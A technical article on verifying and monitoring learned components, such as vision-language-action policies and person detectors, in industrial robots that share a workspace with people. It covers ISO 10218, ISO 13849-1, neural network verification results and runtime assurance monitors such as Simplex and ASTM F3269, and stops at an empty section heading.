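# Verification and Runtime Assurance of Learned Components in Safety-Rated Robots

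## Learned components, safety functions and the ISO robot standards

A safety-rated robot has protective functions, such as stopping when somebody comes too close, that engineers have designed and validated to a stated level of reliability. The methods for doing this were developed for relays, short control programs and light curtains (rows of light beams that stop a machine when a person breaks one). An engineer can write down what each of these should do, list the ways it can fail, and check the design against that list before the machine runs, a step machine builders call verification.

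Robots now also contain learned components, software whose behaviour comes from training on data. One example is a neural network that finds people in camera images. Another is a policy, which turns sensor readings and instructions into movement commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a very general kind of policy, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Nobody can specify what such a network should do for every image it might receive, so the old kind of checking has little to compare its behaviour against. Runtime assurance addresses this problem by letting the learned component drive the robot while a simpler, trusted monitor checks its commands. When the monitor rejects a command, a trusted fallback takes over, usually a controlled stop.

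### An arm at a shared table

Suppose a VLA steers a robot arm bolted to a factory workbench. Given the instruction "put the brackets in the blue tray", the arm picks metal brackets out of a bin one at a time. A worker across the bench inspects the brackets and carries off the good ones. There is no fence, and the worker's hands and the gripper are often within reach of each other.

A learned component here can be in the policy (the VLA), the perception of people, or the monitor itself. The VLA may command the gripper to swing through the space where the worker's forearm is, perhaps because its training data included few forearms. If a trusted part of the controller can stop the arm whatever the VLA commands, that mistake only interrupts production for a few seconds.

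Perception errors are different because they can also corrupt the monitor's input. Suppose the stop depends on a camera and a neural network that detects people, and the network misses the worker, who is bending over the bin with only their back in view. The arm keeps moving, and even a faultless monitor downstream of the network would receive no sign that anyone is there.

A developer could also train the monitor by showing a neural network many dangerous and harmless movements until it can tell them apart. If the monitor then mistakes a dangerous movement for a harmless one, no later component can prevent an injury.

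### From hazard to safety function

Machine safety begins with a risk assessment. The general standard for this is ISO 12100, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. At the table, the gripper can trap a hand against the worktop, a bracket can cut someone, and the arm's elbow can strike the head of someone leaning in. The assessor determines the machine's limits (its purpose, users and space), lists the hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from each, and decides which risks need reducing.

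A learned policy makes the list longer. A conventional robot program repeats a few paths, which the assessor can watch, but a VLA may send the arm anywhere its joints can reach. The cautious assumption is therefore that the arm will eventually make every movement the hardware allows.

The measures then follow a fixed order, which ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2023), adopts from ISO 12100. The first is inherently safe design, such as a lighter arm or a gripper without sharp edges. The second is safeguarding, such as a stop that triggers when a hand comes near. The last is information for use, including warnings and instructions. ISO 13849-1 covers control systems that protect people, and it applies where the assessor has decided to rely on a safety function.

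ISO 13849-1, as reproduced by IDEC, a maker of industrial switches and controls, defines a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. A protective stop qualifies, since losing it while a hand is under the gripper immediately raises the risk of injury. Whether steering the arm qualifies depends on whether the robot has a trusted stop that works for every possible command. If it does, a bad command from the VLA leaves the risk about where the assessor estimated it. If the designers instead rely on the VLA to avoid people, steering is a safety function, and the VLA has to meet the requirements for one.

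ISO 13849-1 draws a similar boundary. It covers the safety-related part of the control system, from the sensor that triggers the safety function, through the logic, to the element that cuts or limits power to the motors. According to ISO's description of the scope, the standard does not cover the rest of the control system. The VLA can therefore stay outside the standard, but a person-detecting network is covered if the stop depends on it, and so is a learned monitor.

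Designers have to describe each safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the current edition from the German Social Accident Insurance association, lists the entries, which include the event that triggers the function, the reaction that leads to the safe state, the permitted response time, the operating modes in which the function must be active, the behaviour on loss of power and the conditions for a restart. For the arm, the trigger might be "any object taller than 5 cm inside this zone", which is easy to specify for a laser scanner because it measures distances. "A human hand inside this zone" is just as easy to write, but what a trained network detects as a hand depends on its training data.

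The same edition also requires designers to minimise people's motivation to defeat a safety function. This is relevant to cautious monitors, because if the arm stopped every time a sleeve crossed the camera's view, somebody would soon find a way to disable the stop.

The safe state is the condition the safety function puts the machine in so that it can do no harm. For most machines, that means removing the energy. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems* (2026), a draft of the companion standard ISO 13849-2, lists de-energising among the basic safety principles, except where losing energy itself creates a hazard, such as a workpiece falling when the clamping force is lost. So the arm's joints should stop and hold, and the gripper should probably stay closed. This matters much more with a ten-kilogram casting above someone's hand than with a small bracket.

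### Random and systematic faults

Safety functions fail for two kinds of reasons. The first is random hardware faults, which come from wear or chance, such as when a relay contact welds shut, a transistor fails, or a stray particle flips a bit in memory (a "soft error", covered in a new annex section of the 2026 draft). Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but manufacturers can measure how often relays of that type fail, and engineers can use such rates to calculate how often the whole function will fail.

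Systematic faults come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or operating procedure. If a programmer typed 300 where the stopping distance should have been 30, the fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, and a new circuit board running the same program has the same fault. Only a change to the design or the procedure removes it.

A trained network's mistakes are systematic faults, although the chip it runs on also has random faults, like any chip. A network that misses a worker in a grey coat against a grey wall will miss that worker again when it receives the same image, even though no part has broken. Duplicating the hardware is a standard defence against random faults because two relays, for example, rarely weld shut in the same hour. It does little against a network's mistakes, since two copies of the same network make the same mistakes.

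The standards address systematic faults mostly by requiring an orderly way of working. DGUV describes the functional safety plan that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 now expressly requires, which sets out activities and responsibilities from specification to later modification. For software, developers follow the "V model", in which they break the specification into smaller and smaller parts, write the code, and then test and review each level against the description they began with. These methods require a description precise enough to compare the code with. The nearest equivalent for a learned component is a training set and a score on some test images, neither of which explains why the network does what it does.

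### Performance levels and what they count

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function in five performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when needed. Older texts use the abbreviation PFHD and call it a probability; DGUV notes that the 2023 edition renamed the measure without changing it technically. The bands below come from IDEC, and the average intervals between dangerous failures are calculated from them.

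| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average hours between dangerous failures | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to about 330,000 | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 to 1 million | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | 3 |

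PL d, the default for a protective stop in the robot standard, means between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in 1 million. An arm that works 2,000 hours a year would lose its protective stop once every 500 to 5,000 years on average. A thousand such arms would together have between one loss every five years and two a year. A lost stop can injure someone only if a person is in the arm's way before anyone notices the failure.

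PFH depends on how reliable the components are and how the designer has arranged them. Three terms describe the arrangement. A category (B, 1, 2, 3 or 4) classifies a subsystem by its resistance to faults and its behaviour after a fault. Diagnostic coverage is the rate of dangerous failures that the system itself detects, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures. Keyence's *PL Parameters* grades it from "none" below 60% to "high" at 99% and above. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts from a single cause, such as a voltage surge that destroys both channels of a two-channel circuit.

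All of these quantities describe parts that work correctly until they break. Diagnostic coverage can account for a camera that goes dark, but it has no obvious meaning when a working camera and network report an empty table while the worker is standing at it, because no internal test will find a fault.

The last column of the table comes from a parallel family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and IEC 62061 applies the same approach to machinery. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, though ISO 13849-1 considers only the first three. PL and SIL are based on the same measure of failure frequency, so their bands line up, and IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee,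 pairs PL c with SIL 1 and PL d with SIL 2.

This lets an integrator use a laser scanner with a SIL rating in a chain whose other parts have PL ratings. The integrator adds the PFH values of the sensor, the logic and the motor cut-off, and the sum has to stay within the band. A learned person detector in that chain would need a PFH value that covered its detection errors as well as its hardware failures.

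### What ISO 10218 covers, and who applies it

Machinery standards come in three types. Type-A standards such as ISO 12100 set out principles for all machines, type-B standards such as ISO 13849-1 deal with one aspect of safety across many machines, and type-C standards deal with one kind of machine. If a type-C standard differs from a type-A or type-B standard, the type-C standard takes precedence for machines built to it. ISO 10218 is the type-C standard for industrial robots.

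ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has two parts. Part 1 is mainly for robot manufacturers and covers the robot as "partly completed machinery", meaning an arm and its controller as they leave the factory, with no gripper and no task. Part 2 covers the robot once it is put to work and is mainly for integrators, the firms that turn a robot into a working installation. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group behind the revision, explains the two central terms in a trade-press article, *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). She writes that a robot application includes the end effector (here the gripper), the workpieces, the task program and the intended use. A robot cell is an application with its safeguards in place, which need not include a fence. A factory that assembles its own cell has to follow Part 2, just as a hired integrator would.

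At the shared table, the manufacturer is responsible for the joints, the controller and the safety functions built into the arm. The integrator is responsible for the gripper, the sharp brackets, the position of the table and the sensors that monitor the worker. The VLA fits most naturally under the task program, which would make the integrator responsible for it too, even if another company trained it and the integrator has never seen the training data.

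Part 1 of ISO 10218 first appeared in 2006, and revised versions of both parts followed in 2011. The 2025 editions took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Much of the effort went into stating explicitly what the older text had only implied. Nelson Shea counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with "just a few" in the 2011 edition. The revision also sorts robots into two classes, with lighter requirements for very weak ones. The United States has adopted both parts in full as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sells.

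The 2025 revision also absorbed ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification, which is a lighter kind of ISO publication than a full standard. It supplemented ISO 10218 with requirements for robots and people who share a workspace. Most of it went into Part 2, and the requirements on the robot itself went into Part 1. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, explains that this is because collaboration depends on the application and not on the robot alone. The committee therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot". A small, slow, padded arm may be harmless with a sponge in its gripper and dangerous with a sharp bracket, so only the application as a whole can be called collaborative.

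Part 2 names three techniques for collaborative applications:

- Hand-guided control (HGC): a person leads the arm by hand, and it moves only under that guidance.
- Speed and separation monitoring (SSM): the robot slows or stops so that a person cannot reach it while it moves dangerously.
- Power and force limiting (PFL): contact may happen, but its force, pressure or energy stays below set limits.

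The 2016 specification had a fourth method, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. The new edition lists monitored standstill as a general safety function instead. Hand-guided control is of little use at the table, because the VLA is there so that nobody has to steer. That leaves SSM, PFL or a mixture of the two. SSM needs sensors that detect the worker reliably. PFL can work without them if contact with the arm is gentle enough at every speed the VLA can command, though the edges of the brackets could still injure the worker.

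### The status of ISO/TS 15066

ISO/TS 15066 formally survived the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, although people in the field often write as if the revision had abolished it. ISO's catalogue entry for the specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), lists it as published and current, last confirmed in 2022, with the stage code for a document "to be revised". In the committee's list of projects, ISO marks as withdrawn both 2011 parts of ISO 10218, which the specification was written to supplement, but not the specification itself. BSI's *AMT/10*, the page of the British robotics committee, has entries as recent as September 2026 and gives the same statuses.

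The future role of ISO/TS 15066 looks narrower. ISS's *Robotics*, an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, records that on 26 February 2025 ISO abandoned an earlier proposal to turn the specification into a full standard. A new project, ISO/AWI 15066-1, began that June. DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, the German institute's entry for the project, lists the 2016 specification as the previous edition and gives the subject as biomechanical thresholds and data, meaning how much force and pressure the human body can take. For a new cell, the working text is ISO 10218-2:2025. The 2016 specification matters mainly for cells designed under it and for the large research literature that cites it.

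### What the standards contain about AI

The published scope of Part 2 does not mention artificial intelligence. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes many uses from Part 2, including underwater, military and medical robots, consumer products, and service robots that the public can access. It also excludes certain hazards, such as the mobility of arms on moving platforms. Neither list includes robots with learned components. The list of main changes in Part 1 includes cybersecurity but not machine learning, and no clause heading in either part refers to machine learning.

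According to DGUV, the introduction to the software section of ISO 13849-1 states that the section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

The scope of ISO 10218 does not mention AI, so the standard applies to the arm at the table as it would to any other arm. It would no longer apply if the same arm and VLA were moved to a café counter, where the public can reach them. The protective stop must meet its required performance level whatever controls the arm, and the scope does not relax the requirements for installations that include a neural network. If the integrator keeps the VLA outside the safety functions, the lack of AI requirements matters little, because those functions use only conventional hardware and software. An integrator who wants to use a trained network to detect the worker must reach the same performance level as with a laser scanner,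 but has no AI-specific software requirements to follow.

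## Why there is no standard way to verify a learned component

An integrator who wants a trained network to trigger a robot arm's protective stop will have difficulty applying the ordinary software requirements, starting with the specification. For conventional safety software, developers write a specification, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review and test the code, and validate the finished function on the machine. Each of these steps relies on the one before it.

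### Specifying, tracing, reviewing and testing a network

A tester can check a laser scanner by putting a block in its zone and seeing whether the arm stops. A camera and neural network must detect any person, including one whose gloved hand is all that shows from behind a bin, without mistaking a worker's reflection in a steel tray for a person. Almost anyone could tell these cases apart on sight, but developers rely on training data because nobody has managed to write the distinction as a rule about pixel values.

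"Safe grasp" is harder still, because it depends on the surroundings as well as the gripper and the bracket. Holding a bracket with its sharp edge down is safe over an empty tray but not over the worker's wrist, and whether the wrist will be there depends on what the worker does next.

The closest thing to official guidance is ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It lists the lack of a specification first among the problems with verification. It describes functions built with machine learning as driven more by observed data than by a specification, so gaps in the data leave gaps in what the function can handle.

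Developers can still write partial requirements. For example, they could require the network to find 99.9% of the hands in 50,000 labelled photographs, each showing one hand, and anyone could check the result. But this requirement doesn't require the photographs to resemble this table, with its lighting and its worker, and it lets the network miss any 50 of the hands.

Tracing normally works line by line. If the arm has to stay still until someone presses the reset button, a developer can point to the few lines of code that enforce this, and a reviewer can ask what each line is for. A network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts together. Nearly all of them contribute a little to nearly every output, so no particular weights implement "detect gloved hands". If a tester finds that the network misses grey coats, the developer has no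 specific part to correct, and usually retrains the network with more examples of grey coats and then checks what else has changed.

Reviewers can learn little about how the network behaves by reading the program that runs it, because the program is mostly instructions to multiply and add, and the same program could run a network for a different task, such as recognising cats.

Testers of ordinary safety code also measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that their tests have executed, because an untested branch may hide a mistake. In a typical network, one image executes nearly every line of code, so a tester reaches almost full coverage with the first image and learns nothing from it. A finer measure would count the combinations of active and inactive neurons, the network's computing units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*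 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAS Xu, a well-known set of research networks for aircraft collision avoidance with only 300 neurons each. Even those neurons could in principle be active or inactive in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

According to *LEAP* (2026), a paper on verifiable robot control, developers can judge an action from a vision-language-action (VLA) model only by running it on the robot, so they find out that an action is invalid only after it has failed.

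### Evidence that lapses

Validation is the final check on the real machine, and its results hold only while the function stays the same. When a programmer changes conventional code, the team works out which parts the change can affect and retests those. Retraining a learned component can alter every weight and therefore any output, so the earlier results no longer apply, even for cases unrelated to the reason for retraining.

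The problem is worst for a system that keeps learning while in use because, as ISO/IEC's report warns, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. An integrator can prevent this by freezing the weights, but every update from the network's supplier would still require new evidence.

The robot's surroundings can also change while the model's weights stay frozen. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a very large VLA that succeeded in 96.8% and 98.6% of trials in two simulated test suites. When the scenes and objects in those suites were altered and the model was not retrained, its average success fell to 45.1%. The smaller models in the comparison did worse. A failed task does not necessarily hurt anyone, but the drop is a reason to distrust a good test score once the scene or objects have changed.

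*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) identified this conflict with the standards long before VLAs existed. It considered factory robots that learn a task by watching someone demonstrate it. The approach in ISO/TS 15066, then still in preparation, required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be available to the assessor in finished form, and it assumed that the assessor could predict every hazardous condition before the robot entered service. A worker who teaches the robot a new task mid-shift breaks both assumptions.

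Learning from a safe demonstration does not guarantee safe behaviour either. Eder and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot learned from a human demonstration to swing up a pendulum, but moved its hand quite differently from the demonstrator. An assessment of the original movement might not hold for the learned one. They suggested moving part of the safety assurance to runtime, where a monitor would have to check only the behaviour the robot is adopting at that moment, not the huge number it could adopt.

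### How much testing would be enough

If nobody can inspect how a network reaches its answers, a developer could in principle just run it for long enough. Suppose that dangerous failures happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a network with rate λ would get through it without a failure at most 5% of the time:

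e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For PL d, the rate must be below one dangerous failure in 1 million hours. The test therefore needs about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. A hundred robots would need almost three and a half years. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million hours.

Conditions have to stay the same throughout, including the weights, the camera, the lighting and the mix of workers and tasks. The hours must also be relevant, because an hour in which nobody comes near the table provides almost no evidence about whether the network detects people.

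Everyday AI reliability is far below this range. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. If only one mistake in 10,000 is dangerous, the robot makes a dangerous mistake every 100 days. At eight hours of work a day, that is one every 800 hours, a rate more than a thousand times the limit for PL d.

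This is only an illustration, because PFH covers random hardware faults, and nobody has to run conventional safety software for 3 million hours either. The standards address software mistakes through the development process, and a team that follows it does not have to quantify the remaining mistakes.

This is reasonable when a reviewer can read both the specification and the code. Otherwise, testing would have to supply nearly all of the confidence, and the 342 years give a rough idea of how much testing that would take. Even this figure may be too low, because the network's failure rate may not be constant and could rise sharply when, for example, a worker in a grey coat joins the shift.

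### Proving something about every input

Formal verification offers more than testing because a proof covers every input in a region. A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. In the most familiar kind, local robustness, the inputs are a photograph and all images that differ from it by at most a small amount, ε, in any pixel, and the network must give them all the same label. A verifier searches for a proof or a counterexample, but often runs out of time before finding either.

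The leading verifiers use bound propagation. They start from the range of each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. In a toy example, a network's input x lies between −1 and 1, its two neurons compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. The verifier must prove that y stays below 1.5.

Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2. The proof fails even though y can never exceed 1, because the ranges don't show that the two neurons are never large at the same time.

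Linear bound propagation keeps some of that information by bounding each neuron with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two upper bounds add up to 1, which proves the condition.

In larger networks even the straight-line bounds are often too loose, so the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each separately. In the toy network, it could treat negative and positive x as separate cases. Each case then has one neuron at zero, and even the simple ranges show that y is at most 1. If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again.

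Each round of splitting can double the number of cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifying such properties is NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method is fast on every problem of this kind. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify a false property but may fail to prove a true one.

### What verifiers managed in 2026

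VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verification tools. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the main track by solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

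The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. Parameters are the numbers learned during training, mostly weights. A problem counts as solved if the tool proved the condition or found a valid counterexample.

| Problem set | What the networks do | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve | certify that a control system stays safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 100% |
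| ViT | classify images with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 61.5% |
| MetaRoom | recognise indoor objects as the camera moves | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 99% |
| VGGNet16 | classify images | 138 million | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, and the winner solved all 18 of its problems, though some changed only a single pixel. The vision transformers in the ViT set are well over a thousand times smaller but proved much harder to verify. Their architecture has more kinds of nonlinear operation than older image networks. This matters for robots because VLAs consist largely of transformers. The ViT models had to be shallow and narrow because transformers are so difficult to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

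Another tool, ACT, solved all 200 of the transformer problems. That may be real progress, but the set is a poor test of whether a verifier certifies false properties, because its designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples. On other sets, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers.

Verifiers themselves have bugs. On a competition benchmark set built to catch false proofs, the winning tool received one penalty and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, received 94. Rounding can also make a verifier's results wrong, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic and the chip that runs the network does not compute exactly. One of the competition organisers' longer-term goals is to require tools to produce a proof along with the verdict.

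VLAs are much larger than any of these networks. Most rely on what Yu and colleagues call relatively small vision-language models, such as one with 2 billion parameters. That is about 14 times as many as VGGNet16 and over 26,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Yu and colleagues' own model has 552 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them at a time.

Results for language models, which also use transformers, are modest. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports attempts to verify the next-word predictions of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, under very small changes to its internal representation of the input. The method certified 54% of 50 samples, but 40% with the larger safety margin needed to eliminate unsound certificates.

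A VLA's output is also harder to verify than a label or a word. ScaleVLA generates each short sequence of movements by refining random noise in four steps, so a proof would have to cover the noise as well as the camera image. It would also have to cover the arm's motion over time, because each movement changes the next image.

### Why a robustness proof leaves the hazard open

Even if faster methods closed the gap in size, a proof of local robustness would do little for the worker at the table, because it covers only tiny changes to one photograph. In the transformer problems, ε is 1/255, so each pixel can change by at most one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. When the worker leans forward a few centimetres, many pixels change by far more than that, and the proof does not cover the new image.

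MetaRoom is closer to robotics, since its problems come from an indoor robot's camera changing position. But the movements are around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is probably less than a lorry passing the factory would shake the camera.

A verifier can also prove that a wrong answer stays the same. If the network overlooks the worker in the original photograph, and the verifier proves that the network's answer is the same throughout the neighbourhood, then the network overlooks the worker in every one of those images. Designers of problem sets can avoid this by choosing photographs that the network classifies correctly, but nobody can choose what the camera will record when the robot is in use.

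Even a network trained to be easier to verify can leave many inputs without a proof. In one set of problems, Ladner and colleagues describe such a network, which labelled 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. For an ε of 2/255, α,β-CROWN could certify a correct answer for only 66% of the photographs, although labelling them is a far simpler task than finding a hand among metal brackets.

Proving that the component labels every possible image correctly would not by itself show that the arm is safe. Harm also depends on the arm's speed, its stopping time and its distance from the worker, which a proof about labels does not cover.

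Verification works much better when a network's inputs are a few physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, so engineers could write ten properties in terms of those quantities, and three of the competing tools solved all 186 resulting problems. The Cersyve problems cover every state within stated bounds, not just states near a few examples, but they involve only two to six variables. A small network that received the arm's speed and its distance from the worker might be verifiable in the same way. Something would still have to measure that distance, and if a camera and a second network did so, the second network would be hard to verify.

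### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 describes these difficulties and the available countermeasures, but a technical report does not set requirements that a product could meet. The 2024 document covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a trained person detector that triggers the arm's stop.
- Conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a laser scanner that can stop the arm whatever the VLA commands.
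- AI as a development tool, for instance to help an engineer design the stop.

The report classifies AI along two scales. One, the usage level, depends on the AI's final effect on the system. Level A covers AI that works within the safety-related system, and level B covers AI that engineers use only while developing it. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI whose separation from the safety function rules out such an effect. Levels A and B are each split in two by whether the AI can lead to automated decisions.

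The technology class depends on how fully existing safety standards can be applied to the technology. Developers can apply the existing standards to class I. They cannot fully apply them to class II, but they can find additional methods that provide the necessary properties. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. Each combination of class and usage level has a qualitative rating of its relative risk.

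A person detector that triggers the stop would be at level A, and a deep network would probably be in class II at best. The VLA would be at level C or D, depending on how well the integrator has separated it from the stop. It might belong at level C if, for example, its erratic movements triggered the stop much more often than the designers had assumed.

Where developers cannot directly show compliance with existing standards, the report offers a "three-stage realization principle", with acceptance criteria for each stage of an AI system. It covers countermeasures including redundancy, diverse designs and a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. This function is essentially the monitor in runtime assurance.

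The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is a draft technical specification. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. ISO/IEC has assigned the work to a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German institute DIN's entry for Part 1, developers are to use that part with the applicable functional safety standards. It would therefore supplement ISO 13849-1 rather than replace it.

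The series was still in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC had registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024, and the vote on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. At that stage, national bodies comment on a text that can still change considerably, so an integrator cannot yet treat its requirements as settled.

### Should a learned component carry a safety function?

Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it, according to ISO/IEC's report. Some safety writers also want to keep AI out of safety systems. In *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman favours safety systems independent of the AI that navigates a robot.

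Much of the case for keeping learned components out follows from the missing evidence, but how they learn is also a problem. ISO/IEC's report describes the risk that training on ever more examples of common cases will steer a function away from rare but real ones, and a safety function exists largely for those rare cases. Images of the worker bending over the bin with only their back in view may make up a tiny share of the training set, and a network can miss all of them while keeping an excellent average score.

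The same report, however, identifies new ways of reducing risk as AI's potential value. A scanner at the table stops the arm whether it detects a hand, a dropped bracket or a cardboard box. A network that could tell them apart would stop the arm less often, so the worker would have less reason to disable the protection. Conventional sensors also miss some hazards. For example, a scanner that sweeps a flat plane just above the bench will not detect a head that stays above the plane. If no conventional device can deal with a hazard, the alternative to an imperfect network may be to leave the worker unprotected or not use the robot.

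How much verification a network needs depends largely on what it has the power to do. If it can only add stops to those that a conventional safety function already triggers, the worker is no worse protected than before when the network misses a hand, and the integrator does not have to claim a performance level for it. This holds only if the integrator does not run the arm faster because the network is there, since the worker would then depend on it. Some of the added stops will be false alarms.

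A network that can cancel a stop, for example by classifying the object in the scanner's zone as a box, is part of the safety function whatever the integrator's documents call it, because one wrong classification removes the protection. This arrangement has the weakest evidence behind it, but the commercial pressure to use it is greatest because it would save the most production time.

Developers could try to strengthen the evidence by combining two different networks and stopping the arm if either detects a person. If each network missed one hand in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one hand in a million. But both might miss a grey sleeve against a grey wall. If just a tenth of each network's misses had a shared cause, the pair would miss about one hand in 10,000, a hundred times as many. To claim the one-in-a-million figure, the developers would have to show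 that the mistakes are independent, which is difficult when nobody can list the causes of the misses.

For the arm at the table, the case for keeping the network out of the stop function is currently stronger, because a conventional sensor or a limit on contact force is probably sufficient. Including the network could become easier to justify for a narrow task with frozen weights, realistic test data and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar conditions. Certified vision devices are the obvious place to look for evidence that these conditions can be met. European law imposes additional duties for some safety components that use machine learning.

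## How a runtime assurance monitor decides when to intervene

If the VLA controlling the arm is not part of the safety functions, a monitor has to check its commands many times a second. Because braking takes time and distance, the monitor has to block a command while the arm can still stop before the gripper reaches a worker, but preferably not much earlier, to avoid needless stops.

### The Simplex architecture

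Most monitors of this kind descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1998. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast, complicated one. The system runs the fast program first, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks whether the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program takes over. The user always gets a correctly sorted list, usually quickly, even though nobody has verified the fast program.

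A robot's commands are harder to check because there is no single right way to reach for a bracket. Sha's approach allows a command, even a clumsy one, if a simple, trusted controller could still recover from the resulting state.

The same pattern protects F-16 pilots from flying into the ground, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

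### The aviation standard, ASTM F3269

Aviation has turned this design into a published standard, ASTM International's F3269. The first edition came out in 2017, and the current one is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). The standard offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that developers can't certify by traditional methods. The table lists the standard's names for the parts, as Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues define them in *ASTM F3269*, with their equivalents at the shared table.

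| Part | Name in ASTM F3269 | At the shared table |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Complex function | The VLA |
| Monitor | Safety monitor | The program that checks each command |
| Switch | RTA switch | The logic that passes on either the VLA's command or the braking command |
| Fallback | Recovery function | A controlled stop |
| Check on incoming data | Input manager | Tests for missing, late or implausible sensor readings |

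Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to write the 2021 edition, explain two of its requirements. The trusted parts, however simple, need the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed without them. Designers must also establish that, in every condition in which the complex function may operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the system safe. If either is missing, they have to add it or rule out that condition. For example, if the arm's controlled stop can't hold a ten-kilogram casting, the VLA is not allowed to pick up castings.

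The approach also helps when developers retrain a network, which invalidates earlier evidence about it. ASTM states that the 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. The integrator could replace the VLA every month without verifying the monitor again, as long as the only VLA output the monitor relies on is the command it is checking.

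F3269 is for aircraft, mainly uncrewed ones, and following it would not show that a robot meets ISO 10218. A robot builder can still use it as a worked-out list of the parts of a runtime assurance system and what each part must do.

### The induction argument

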